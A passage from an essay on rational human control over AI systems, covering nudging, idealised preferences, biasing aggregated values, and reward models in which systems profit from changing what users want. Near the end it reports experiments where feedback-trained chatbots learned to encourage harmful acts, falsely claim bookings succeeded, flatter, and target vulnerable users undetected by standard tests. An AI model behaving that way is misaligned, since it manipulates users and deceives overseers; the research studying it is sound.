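2. If the system gave someone a preference by a route that is insensitive to reasons, that preference is not well reasoned.
3. Undue nudging and coercion through the system either give people such preferences or stop them from expressing the well-reasoned preferences they have.
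4. A system can satisfy the preferences people state, however they came to state them.
5. So a system can satisfy every preference its stakeholders state while they lack rational control over it.

Here, a system "answers to" a preference if it would act differently were the preference different, as in the tracking condition. The conclusion is only that this effect is possible, and it does not show that any existing system has it. The fourth premise is easy to accept, since software can book whatever a profile lists without checking how the entry got there, but the first three need more care.

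### Testing the premises

The first premise follows from the working definition of rational control, and it does not require a separate preference about every decision. A man who is bored by electricity tariffs may let an assistant switch suppliers for him. He still controls his tariff, through a preference about who should choose it, if he thought about handing over the choice and could take it back.

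The premise also doesn't imply that each stakeholder gets her way. Kuilman and colleagues imagine an assistant that leaves plane tickets out of someone's travel plans because other people's preferences outweigh her wish to arrive quickly. They say that such a system may be under meaningful control without being under her control. If the others reasoned well and her preference counted in the decision, the group has rational control and she has a share in it.

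The second premise, about preferences that come from the system, is too strong. A preference is well reasoned if it now responds to the reasons a person recognises, even if it originally came from the system. Suppose the consultant goes through a year of receipts, finds that she changed one trip in three, and works out that flexible tickets saved her firm money. The ticked box gave her the preference, but she would now drop it if the sums came out differently. The premise should therefore cover only preferences that a person has not properly reviewed since acquiring them. Going through the receipts is a proper review because the assistant did not select them, but asking the assistant whether flexible tickets suit her might not be.

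It also matters whether one looks for the insensitivity in the consultant's own reasoning or in the whole process that produced her preference. If she took the ticked box as advice, her own reasoning was not at fault. But the assistant would have ticked the flexible fare whether or not it suited her, so the whole process, from the facts about her trips to her preference, would not have led her to prefer cheap fares if those had suited her better. By contrast, a system that chooses messages only by counting clicks could still leave someone with a well-reasoned preference, if the message that drew the most clicks was an accurate table of prices.

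Coercion fits the third premise differently from nudging. The courier who accepts Sunday shifts for fear of losing hours may still have a well-reasoned preference for free Sundays, so the threat may not count as undue influence in the strict sense. The threat belongs in the argument because the scheduling software learns from her acceptances, which hide that preference. If she could safely enter "no Sundays" in her profile and the company ignored it, she would also lack control, but anyone could see that the system had failed to satisfy a stated preference. The conclusion about satisfying every stated preference applies only when the pressure also affects the preferences people state.

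Calling an influence "undue" means that nobody had a good enough reason for it, and the argument about control does not need that moral judgement. A court may order that a convicted drunk driver's car stay locked until he passes a breath test. The order reduces his control over the car, and the court has good reason for it. In the same way, an influence on someone's preferences could reduce her rational control and be justified.

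### Following what people would want

If people's stated preferences may be a product of influence, a developer could try to build an assistant that follows what its user would want after careful thought. Kuilman and colleagues point out that "what I really want" might mean the preference my choices reveal, the one I state, or the one I would have if I were rational and informed. The consultant's choices and statements now both favour flexible tickets, so only the third kind of preference could correct for the ticked box's influence.

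In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept informed preferences as a partial solution, suited to cases in which people change their minds because they learn facts or think harder. But people also change by drifting, by deciding to become different, or by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In those cases the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one, and an assistant that works out what its user "would want" has to start from either her earlier or her later preferences.

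Such an assistant also creates its own control problem. Suppose the consultant asks for a cheap ticket and the assistant books a flexible one because it thinks she would agree if she knew more. She can ask it to justify the booking, but Kuilman and colleagues expect that questioning it until she understood would take a lot of time and make the assistant less effective. Otherwise she has to accept that she does not understand what it is doing, and then she cannot tell when to step in. She might even accept a plainly wrong booking because she assumes the assistant knows better.

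Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a similar doubt about the philosopher Veluwenkamp's proposal that systems should respond only to good reasons, whatever motivates the user. A self-driving car of this kind would refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, which seems sensible. It might also refuse to take a gambling addict to the casino to gamble away his child's college fund. Kozlovski doubts that the car should stop him, even though the trip is a terrible idea.

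Even a system that perfectly predicts what a person would come to want might not preserve his rational control. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, describe someone who asks an image generator for a modern coffee shop and, after seeing several pictures, realises that he wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. They then imagine a system that predicts this preference and produces a picture of the café at once. He may well reject it, because he has not made the comparisons that would have led him to want it. A system that follows idealised preferences acts on preferences that nobody has yet formed, and people exercise rational control only through preferences they have formed themselves.

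### Outside causes

Every preference has causes outside the person who holds it, but the argument does not apply to all preferences. It applies only to those formed in a way that is insensitive to reasons, and many outside influences, such as a good teacher, supply reasons.

Fourati and colleagues make the sceptic's point harder to dismiss. They argue that in some tasks people have no settled aim until they start work. Working with an AI system can then affect an aim in three ways. It can reveal one, as when a researcher knows what her paper contributes but finds the words only by comparing drafts. It can refine one, turning a wish to be persuasive into standards of clarity and rigour. Or it can constitute a new one, as when a designer who began with a taste for minimalism ends up judging every design by how accessible it is. Nobody could remove the system's influence on the designer without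 also removing the process by which she arrived at her aim.

Fourati and colleagues therefore distinguish influence, which they consider unavoidable in such work, from manipulation, which steers people while undermining their ability to recognise, inspect, contest or redirect the steering. This distinction fits the argument well, because the designer has lost no control if she can see how her standards changed and could change them back.

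Still, the sceptic overlooks one reason the origin of a preference matters. If the consultant's mother taught her to be thrifty, nobody would take her thrift as a sign that she controls her mother. But when the assistant gives her a preference and then follows it, she can appear to control the assistant. Similarly, a thermostat mounted on a radiator responds accurately to the temperature around it, but that temperature comes mostly from the radiator, so the room may stay cold.

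When people form their aims in conversation with a system, the preferences it responds to cannot be wholly independent of it. A more realistic requirement is that a person could have formed different aims if her reasons had supported them. Fourati and colleagues warn of "target collapse", in which a system narrows people's aims too early to the few options it makes prominent, so that different users end up wanting similar things. If travellers with very different jobs all preferred flexible fares after six months with the assistant, this would suggest that the assistant had shaped this preference more than their reasons had. It would not be proof, because flexible fares might have become cheaper for everyone in the meantime.

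### Small influences

Someone may accept all this and reply that the consultant still has plenty of control. She decides where to go, when to leave and whether to travel at all, and the assistant has influenced only her choice of fare.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Rational control comes in degrees and can cover some matters but not others, so an influence on fares defeats her control over fares alone, and one ticked box on one trip hardly does even that. But small influences can add up when one assistant handles many parts of someone's life, and some small choices affect many others. The assistant might nudge her into turning off price alerts, or into letting it read her e-mail so that it can time its suggestions. Each choice takes a second but makes it harder for her to notice or resist later nudges. An influence on how she supervises the assistant therefore deserves more concern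 than an equally strong influence on which seat she picks.

### Influence that people authorise

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. When the song begins, he begs them to untie him, and they tie him tighter. The crew go against the only preference he now expresses, but he is still in command because they are doing what he decided when he could think clearly. The consultant is in the opposite position, since her assistant does everything she says but she is not in command.

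People can make similar arrangements with software. A smoker might ask her assistant to hide tobacco shops on her map for three months and to nag her whenever she searches for cigarettes. Someone who wants to love opera might tell a music service to keep playing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that people change their own values by, for example, practising an art form to appreciate it better. These influences may work partly by habit or irritation, but people exercise rational control when they use them to act on a preference they reached by reasoning.

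Many of the permissions people give to software are less informed and less limited than Ulysses's order. He gave it before he heard the song, he knew what the crew would do and why, and it lapsed once the ship had passed. A user who accepts terms that let a company "personalise her experience" does not know how she will be influenced or towards what, and her permission has no end date. If she accepted because the assistant had already ticked the box, her permission resulted from the nudging it is supposed to excuse.

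Even a good permission raises a harder problem. Suppose that after two months the smoker tells her assistant to show the shops again. She may be having a craving, or she may have thought it over and decided that she would rather smoke. Ulysses's crew knew that the song was causing his pleas, but the assistant receives the same request in both cases. If it refuses, it may override a well-reasoned preference, and if it obeys at once, the arrangement is useless. She could agree at the start that any such request takes effect after two days, which would give a craving time to pass while still letting a considered decision take effect. A permission that she could never withdraw might begin as an exercise of rational control, but it would end her control over the matter by preventing her from revising it.

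### Influence that improves judgement

An influence may also improve someone's judgement. If the assistant notices that the consultant underestimates how often her meetings are rescheduled and shows her last year's diary, it gives her a reason to revise her estimate, and that influence should not be called undue.

A default can benefit someone without giving him a reason to choose it. Suppose a canteen app preselects lentils for a man who would have ordered chips. He gets used to them and feels better, and a year later he reads about nutrition and decides that the app was right. His preference is now well reasoned, but during that year he was healthier without having any more control over his lunch than before. Benefiting from an influence doesn't give a person control over its source, so a defender of the app would do better to argue that the benefit justified the default.

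Fourati and colleagues consider a system that predicts which aim a user would eventually endorse and then talks him into it with a compelling explanation. They reply that if the explanation draws his attention to things he had missed or reorders his priorities, it achieves in one exchange what would otherwise take a long exploration. This is a plausible account of how aims form, but it does not show that he reasoned well. They allow that several explanations might bring him to the same aim. A system that picks whichever will succeed would use a bad argument as readily as a good one, and he would endorse the aim either way. He has rational control only if a good objection could have led him to refuse.

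### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge the first premise more directly. They think AI systems should not generally be guided by preferences, because people construct preferences from deeper reasons and values, and preferences shift over time and between settings. They allow that a system can reasonably follow preferences in a narrow task such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how much comfort they would give up to save time. For a general assistant that helps someone over many years, they propose norms suited to its role. They observe that developers already do something similar when they ask people to rate a chatbot's answers for training, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than report what they would want for themselves.

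They sketch an ideal assistant. It does not assume it knows what someone wants, or carry her preferences over from one setting to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects her values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it might refuse to help her hurt someone.

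If AI systems should answer to norms like these, the first premise seems to ask for the wrong kind of control. But the norms forbid manipulation, so a travel assistant that followed them would leave the box unticked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on the norms, and ranking one norm above another expresses a preference in the broad sense used here. If a company's own assistant had persuaded the public that good assistants always preselect an option, the public's agreement to that norm would have the same defect as the consultant's taste for flexible tickets.

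The objection does require conceding that rational control is only one of the things to ask of an AI system, and that it operates within limits. Stakeholders can reason well and still want the system to do something it should not, such as cheat a third party. Similarly, a pharmacist's customers decide which treatments to accept but not what she may sell without a prescription.

Norms also help when nudging has changed someone's preferences. If the consultant's preferences before and after six months of nudging conflict, we can't use either set to decide which one the assistant should have followed. But a rule against steering customers on the basis of hidden commissions applies whatever she now prefers.

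### When reasons do not settle a choice

Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If neither is better, it would still be odd to call them exactly equal in value, as if the person might as well toss a coin. Raz calls such options incommensurate and thinks people face them most of the time. Other examples range from choosing between coffee and tea to choosing between an operation that prolongs life with severe pain and a shorter life without the pain.

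Under the definition, a preference between the two careers can be well reasoned even if reasons favour neither. Someone who chooses law has a well-reasoned preference if she would reconsider on learning that she would hate the hours, even though her reasons would also have permitted the clarinet. These choices therefore don't threaten the argument merely because reasons favour neither career.

The other threat is more serious. If an assistant tips her towards law, her reasons fully support that choice, so it is hard to say what she has lost. The ticked box failed the test of whether she would have ended up with a different choice if her reasons had been different, but the assistant may pass it. An assistant could refuse to recommend law whenever law was clearly the worse option and still decide every close case in favour of whichever college paid it.

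What she has lost depends on how people should choose when reasons run out. Some philosophers think the choice is difficult because the standard for a good career is vague, and say that one may arbitrarily adopt a more precise standard, such as judging careers mainly by their security. Ruth Chang holds instead that the options are "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. In her view, a person can then commit to one option, and the commitment gives them a new reason to pursue it. Chang thinks people shape their identities through such commitments.

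On Chang's view, an assistant that sways the student toward one career has made a choice that was hers to make, even though both careers were good. On the vagueness view, she loses less, but someone still has to adopt a more precise standard, and an assistant that describes every career by its salary has adopted one for her. Either way, to have rational control over such a choice, she needs a preference that responds to reasons, and she must also settle the matter herself or knowingly hand it to someone else. This is easy with coffee and tea, because most people would happily leave that choice to a default.

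Kozlovski presents the problem as a gap in theories of meaningful human control and leaves the solution to later work. He examines three accounts of how a system should track human reasons and finds that none covers what the system should do when the relevant reasons leave several options open. For personal decisions, the system could lay out the options and take no side, like the good assistant described by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. This approach is less useful for a self-driving car that has to pick a route within a second.

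### Shaping the values of a group

Many AI systems serve large groups of people, and some theorists propose to set a system's aims by combining everyone's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain the mathematical case for this, which comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that an AI system and all the people it serves maximise expected utility, that the people share the same beliefs about what is likely, and that the system prefers any outcome that everyone prefers. Its utility for an outcome *x* must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

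U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here *Uᵢ* is the value person *i* gives the outcome and *wᵢ* is the weight the system gives that person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such values are always comparable between people, but the formula clearly shows how someone could change the result.

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum 2024) classifies the ways people could bias an AI system that follows a society's combined values. Designers have to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and anyone who influences one of these decisions can bias the outcome. A designer might count only allies, ask loaded questions or borrow the methods used to gerrymander electoral districts. Once the system is in use, others could change the population it measures. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone who holds rival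 values, and the system, working as designed, adopts the survivors' values.

As a milder example, suppose a city's planning system has to choose between a bus lane and parking, and only three residents are affected. Ana and Ben each value the bus lane 2 points more than parking, while Carl values it 3 points less. A shop owner wants parking.

| What the shop owner arranges | Weighted sum for the bus lane | The system chooses |
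|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | Bus lane |
| The system does not count Ana | 2 − 3 = −1 | Parking |
| Targeted messages reduce Ana's 2 to 0 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | Parking |
| Carl's values get a weight of 1.5 | 2 + 2 − 4.5 = −0.5 | Parking |

The system follows the formula in every row. If the messages influenced Ana in a way that was insensitive to reasons, the residents' lack of rational control has the same source as the consultant's. If the system leaves Ana out or gives Carl extra weight, the group loses control even though everyone may be reasoning well. Undue influence is therefore only one way a group can lose control.

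Baum's definition of manipulation is broader than the one used here. It includes any action that changes a society's combined values to suit the person acting, so the shop owner would be manipulating Ana even if he convinced her with accurate bus timetables. Baum accepts that some manipulation, such as teaching ethics, is good. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. They cannot take it from society's combined values, because the standard helps determine those values. One candidate is a rule against impairing people's ability to form preferences, but adopting it would be a value judgement by the designers.

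Current training methods are open to similar influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a finding that pooling many raters' judgements to train a language model is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats in each voter's ranking. Under a Borda count, adding or removing a losing option can change the winner. Whoever selects the answers that raters compare may therefore influence what the model learns, even if every rater judges carefully.

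Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public should have a say much earlier, including over whether to build a system, what data to train it on and what it should optimise. This would make it harder for a single company to bias the result, but it would also create more opportunities to shape the public's views. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body, such as a council advised by experts, to decide how much weight each group's preferences get, but somebody would still have to choose and brief the council's members.

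### Power over preferences

Some political philosophers think the larger problem with automated influence is structural, so the case against it should not start with what happens between a system and one user. They regard most targeted advertising as a weak influence on any one person, often over something minor. But a few companies hold the data and the tools, can slightly shift the behaviour of whole populations, and are the only ones who know how well the tools work. If an assistant with ten million users changed the vote of one user in 500, that would be 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, though hardly anyone could complain of a serious personal wrong. Trust can suffer even if the influence fails, because people have little reason to listen to opponents they believe a company is influencing.

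This critique makes an important correction to the argument. Even if a user resists every nudge and reasons well about everything, an unaccountable company can still have the power to shape what her neighbours want. Better labels and consent forms would not change that, and neither would her leaving if everyone else stayed. The estimate that individual effects are small may be less secure, because it rests largely on research into advertising, and an assistant that talks with someone every day has more opportunities to influence them than an advert does.

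The wrong to individuals is more than a symptom of unequal power. A town's elected council might own the local assistant, publish its code and share its benefits equally, but instruct it to steer residents towards the council's own projects by exploiting their haste. Power in this town would be far more accountable than in one that depends on a private company, yet residents would still acquire preferences in a way that does not respond to reasons. If the assistant also steered how they voted, election results would no longer be evidence that they approved of the council. A fair distribution of power needs voters who can form their own preferences, so the structural critique depends on the capacity that the argument about individuals is meant to protect.

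The two approaches lead to different remedies. A company can fix the consultant's assistant by emptying the box and disclosing the commission. Reducing the company's power over a population requires competition, public oversight or limits on what one firm may run, and each has drawbacks. For example, a regulator strong enough to stop a company from shaping what voters want would have to supervise the company's tools, and could be tempted to use them.

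## How training for satisfaction can reward changing what people want

A company can unintentionally change what people want. If engineers train a system to please its users, and its actions affect what pleases them, the training may reward it for making them easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They point out that existing methods of fitting AI systems to human preferences treat those preferences as fixed. The methods therefore do not specify whether a system should satisfy the preferences a person used to have, has now or will have later.

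### A model of changing preferences

Engineers often model a learning system as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and collects a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward in total. Carroll and colleagues add the person to this model. Their "dynamic reward" version has five parts:

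- *S* is the set of possible states of the world, and *sₜ* is the state at step *t*.
- *Θ* is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, and *θₜ* is the one she is in at step *t*. It includes everything about her that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the system, and *aₜ* is the action it takes at step *t*.
- *T*(*sₜ₊₁*, *θₜ₊₁* | *sₜ*, *θₜ*, *aₜ*) is the probability of each possible next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the system's action.
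- *R_θ*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*) is the reward for a step, meaning the value that the person gives it when she is in cognitive state *θ*.

The system can influence the person because her next cognitive state, *θₜ₊₁*, depends on the system's action, *aₜ*. She may value the same step differently in different cognitive states, so an instruction to maximise her reward is incomplete until someone decides which *θ* to judge it by. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function she could come to have.

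The model has no symbol for reasons. *θ* changes both when a person learns a fact and when someone plays on her fears. Carroll and colleagues found that they could keep the mathematics of an example and make objectionable influence look desirable by telling a different story about it. We can therefore use the model to tell when a system gains by changing a person, but not whether the change is undue.

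### Two evenings of news

Suppose a news app chooses what to show a reader on two evenings. At the start, an evening of varied news is worth 10 points to her and an evening of outrage is worth 6. After one evening of outrage her tastes change for good, and from then on outrage is worth 16 and varied news 4. The numbers are invented, and real tastes rarely change so fast. The app can choose among four programmes:

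| Programme | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, varied | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Outrage, outrage | 6 + 16 = 22 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 16 + 16 = 32 |
| Varied, outrage | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| Outrage, varied | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 10 = 16 | 16 + 4 = 20 |

If the app scores each evening by the preferences she has that evening, it should show outrage twice. Outrage scores 4 points less than varied news on the first evening, when she prefers varied news, but 6 points more on the second. If the app scores both evenings by her initial preferences, it should show varied news twice, which totals 20 points compared with 12 for outrage.

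If it uses her final preferences, outrage again scores higher. The last column shows the score each programme gets from the reader it produces, following Carroll and colleagues, so varied news still gets 20 from the reader who saw nothing else. The gap is wider if the outraged reader scores both programmes, because she gives outrage 32 and varied news 8.

None of these ways of scoring is neutral. Scoring by current preferences lets the app make up for displeasing the reader by changing her preferences to ones it can satisfy better. Scoring by initial preferences seems to protect her only because she happened to start with a taste for varied news. If she had started out preferring outrage, the app would keep serving it even after she had thought better of it. Scoring by final preferences means judging the app's influence by the preferences it produced.

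Averaging the three scores does not avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice determines what the reader will come to like. With equal weights, outrage averages 22 and varied news 20, so outrage wins. If the initial preferences count double, outrage falls to 19.5 and varied news wins.

### How training methods choose a side

Developers seldom make this choice openly, but Carroll and colleagues argue that developers make it implicitly through their training methods. Many recommender systems learn to maximise clicks over time. A click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so these systems in effect maximise how well users' preferences are satisfied at the time of each click. In one of the paper's examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy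 theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. The total is positive from the third exposure onwards, so by then the system has gained by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and cannot return from the second to the first. If the person's average satisfaction per step after the change would exceed the best average she could have without it, then any system that maximises current satisfaction will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. The news reader meets this condition, since she would give outrage 16 points every evening from then on, compared with 10 for varied news.

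Other developers first model what someone wants and then train a system to satisfy that model, which can amount to scoring the system by the person's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a user, Charlie, who currently approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie was about to question them. Retraining it later might not help, because by then its encouragement could have kept his views in place.

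A system that ignores any change in preferences can still have a reason to cause one, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him to become a poet, and he will hate that life once he is living it. The assistant changes his preferences because the life he initially wanted leads him to want something else.

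Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare finished answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to scoring by final preferences, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Raters may prefer an answer because it is better, but also because it flatters them or hides something from them. The researchers acknowledge that their comparisons between training methods and scoring rules depend on simplifications.

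A developer could instead make the system short-sighted. An app that looked only one evening ahead would show varied news both times, because 10 is higher than 6 at each step. Some kinds of influence also take several steps, and a short-sighted system would never learn them. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately, and users lose trust in the recommendations only later. A system has to look further ahead to account for that loss of trust, which is partly why YouTube explored training over longer periods. How far ahead a system should look therefore depends on the kind of influence, and one system may be capable of several kinds.

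The paper also considers always scoring the system by the preferences a person would have in one "correct" cognitive state, such as being free of bias. Someone must then decide which version of her has authority, as with other idealised preferences. Derek's case also shows that a system serving even the correct preferences might lead her away from them.

### Influence that every version of a person would accept

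Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter standard of their own. A policy *π* is "unambiguously desirable" if each version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the system do nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here *EU_θ* is the total reward the person expects when she judges every step from cognitive state *θ*, and *π_noop* is the policy of inaction. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one for which any policy that is better for one version of the person is worse for another.

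Suppose that without the app the reader would find varied news elsewhere. Her initial self would rate those two evenings at 20, and her outraged self would rate them at 8. Two evenings of outrage fail the test, because her initial self rates them at only 12. Now suppose the app could offer an investigative series that doesn't change her tastes. If her initial self rates it at 14 an evening and her outraged self at 5, two evenings of it pass, because her initial self prefers them to the varied news by 28 to 20 and her outraged self by 10 to 8.

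If her outraged self would value the series at only 3 an evening, the series fails, with 6 against 8. The app is then not allowed to show it, although the actual reader would much prefer it. Her outraged self can rule out the series because *Θ* contains every cognitive state that some policy could bring about, including one that would exist only if the app created it. In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy that passes.

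The standard can also forbid influence that people are glad of afterwards. A therapy chatbot might be able to help a man who avoids all company to enjoy it. He would be grateful once he had friends, but at present he would rather be left alone, so the standard requires the chatbot to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues recognise that this is a difficulty for tutors and therapy chatbots, whose main purpose may be helpful influence. They suggest that if no action passes the test, the developer should consider whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice for the news app, but less so for the chatbot. Doing nothing also affects the man, and the test uses those effects as its baseline whether or not they are good.

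### Penalising departures from natural change

People's tastes change on their own, so Carroll and colleagues measure influence against "natural reward evolution", the way a person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing. A system influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways her reward function could develop.

A developer could score each step by the preferences the user would have had at that point without the system. If the reader would have kept her taste for varied news, outrage scores lower, by 12 to 20. If she would have tired of varied news anyway, the app could adapt to her new taste. This is more flexible than scoring by initial preferences, but Derek's assistant would still make him a poet. A stricter rule forbids the system to change how the user's preferences develop at all, and lets it maximise her current satisfaction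 within that limit. In most of the paper's examples, the system can satisfy this rule only by doing nothing.

Penalising a recommender for shifting users' preferences is gentler than a ban. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) tested such a penalty on simulated users. In one comparison, a recommender without the penalty scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at the time, −0.08 by the preferences they started with, and −1.09 by those they would have had under random recommendations. With the penalty, the first score fell to 5.28, but the other two rose to 6.21 and 4.57.

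Whether a penalty deters the news app from changing the reader's tastes depends on its size and whether it recurs. If the app loses 3 points once for changing her tastes, its score for two evenings of outrage falls from 22 to 19, below the 20 it would get for varied news. But over three evenings outrage scores 6 + 16 + 16 = 38 against 30, so a single deduction of 3 is no longer enough. The app would have to lose points on every evening that her tastes differed from their natural course. In this example, a deduction of 6 an evening would be enough for any number of evenings.

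It is also hard to know what the natural course is. Nobody can observe what this reader would have liked if she had never opened the app, and she might have opened a worse one instead. Random recommendations are convenient to use as a substitute in a simulation, but they don't match what people would otherwise read. Natural change also need not be good. If her friends are already drawing her towards outrage, a penalty for departing from the natural course would apply to an app that slowed this change but not to one that let it continue.

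### Removing the incentive to influence

Another approach removes the system's incentive to change someone's preferences, though the system may still affect them by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this approach to "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, since a developer may have no right to rank them.

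The method begins with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from the system's actions to the things they affect and on to its reward. The system has an incentive to control a thing if a path of arrows leads from an action through that thing to the reward. In the news app, one path runs from showing outrage, through the reader's new taste for it, to her greater satisfaction the next evening. The developer keeps this path out of the score by calculating

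score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

where *a* is the action under consideration, *ā* is a default action, *Z_ā* is the delicate state as it would have been after the default action, and *U* is the total reward. The app still gets credit for pleasing the reader as she would have been anyway, but none for any extra pleasure that comes from having changed her.

The developer has to estimate *Z_ā*, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest doing this by simulating a policy that people trust, forecasting how the delicate state tends to develop, or freezing it at its present value. If the app froze the reader's preferences as they were on the first evening, it would again score outrage at 12 and varied news at 20.

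They illustrate the method with a machine whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points, but a person is standing on it, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary learning system pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A system trained with the path-specific score takes the long path, since it gets no credit for moving the person. But if the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. In the same way, the news app would serve a taste for outrage that the reader had picked up from her friends, but would not try to create one.

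Removing the incentive to change preferences does not stop them from changing. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded recommenders for clicks and assumed that people grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

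The method is therefore safe only where preferences are "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but admit that stability seems hard to prove. They also describe a possible failure in which the article that most interests someone with a certain world view would also radicalise him, so an app could radicalise him just by interesting him.

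The developer also needs to know what causes what. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which sets out the theory behind these diagrams, acknowledges this and adds that the diagrams do not show the relative strength of incentives. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone generally cannot measure the path-specific effect, so the developer has to add assumptions or rely on a simulation, which is harder to do for a reader's political views than for an ice cream.

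### Training chatbots on users' approval

These models show that a system could gain by influencing people, but not that it would learn how through ordinary training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained it on these ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

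Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style talks, users said they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft and liked encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip so that it would not have to report the failure.
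- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and rated it higher.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold, however extreme.

In another test of the therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. A developer who checked only the model's average behaviour across users would have missed the problem.

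Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples did little in the therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, this stopped the lying, but the model began discouraging users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

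The experiments support part of the worry about changing preferences. Most of the learned behaviour exploited the simulated users' existing weaknesses rather than giving them new preferences. The cases closest to changing preferences are the traveller who loses interest in the trip and the user who is persuaded to smoke and whose later ratings depend on having smoked. Williams and colleagues admit that the setup for the second case was unrealistic. They did not test real people, citing the cost and the ethical problems, and argue that a few vulnerable users would be enough for the result to matter. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase, so the experiments do not test the prediction that influence earns more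 reward over longer periods.

Later work has found milder forms of the same tendency in more realistic settings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that the training raised error rates by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by about 11 when the user had stated a belief. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Users trusted the flattering models more, and the paper warns that users' positive feedback could train later models to flatter more. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, reports that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

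A chatbot's flattery can keep someone's existing beliefs in place without leading them to new preferences that are easier to satisfy. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how flattery might also lead to such preferences. A user who keeps quarrelling with someone gets agreeable replies from a chatbot, so he returns and reveals more about himself. The system could then exploit what he has revealed to narrow his choices towards a hidden goal. The paper presents this as a mechanism to test and says that existing studies do not establish the whole sequence.

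### Governing how preferences develop

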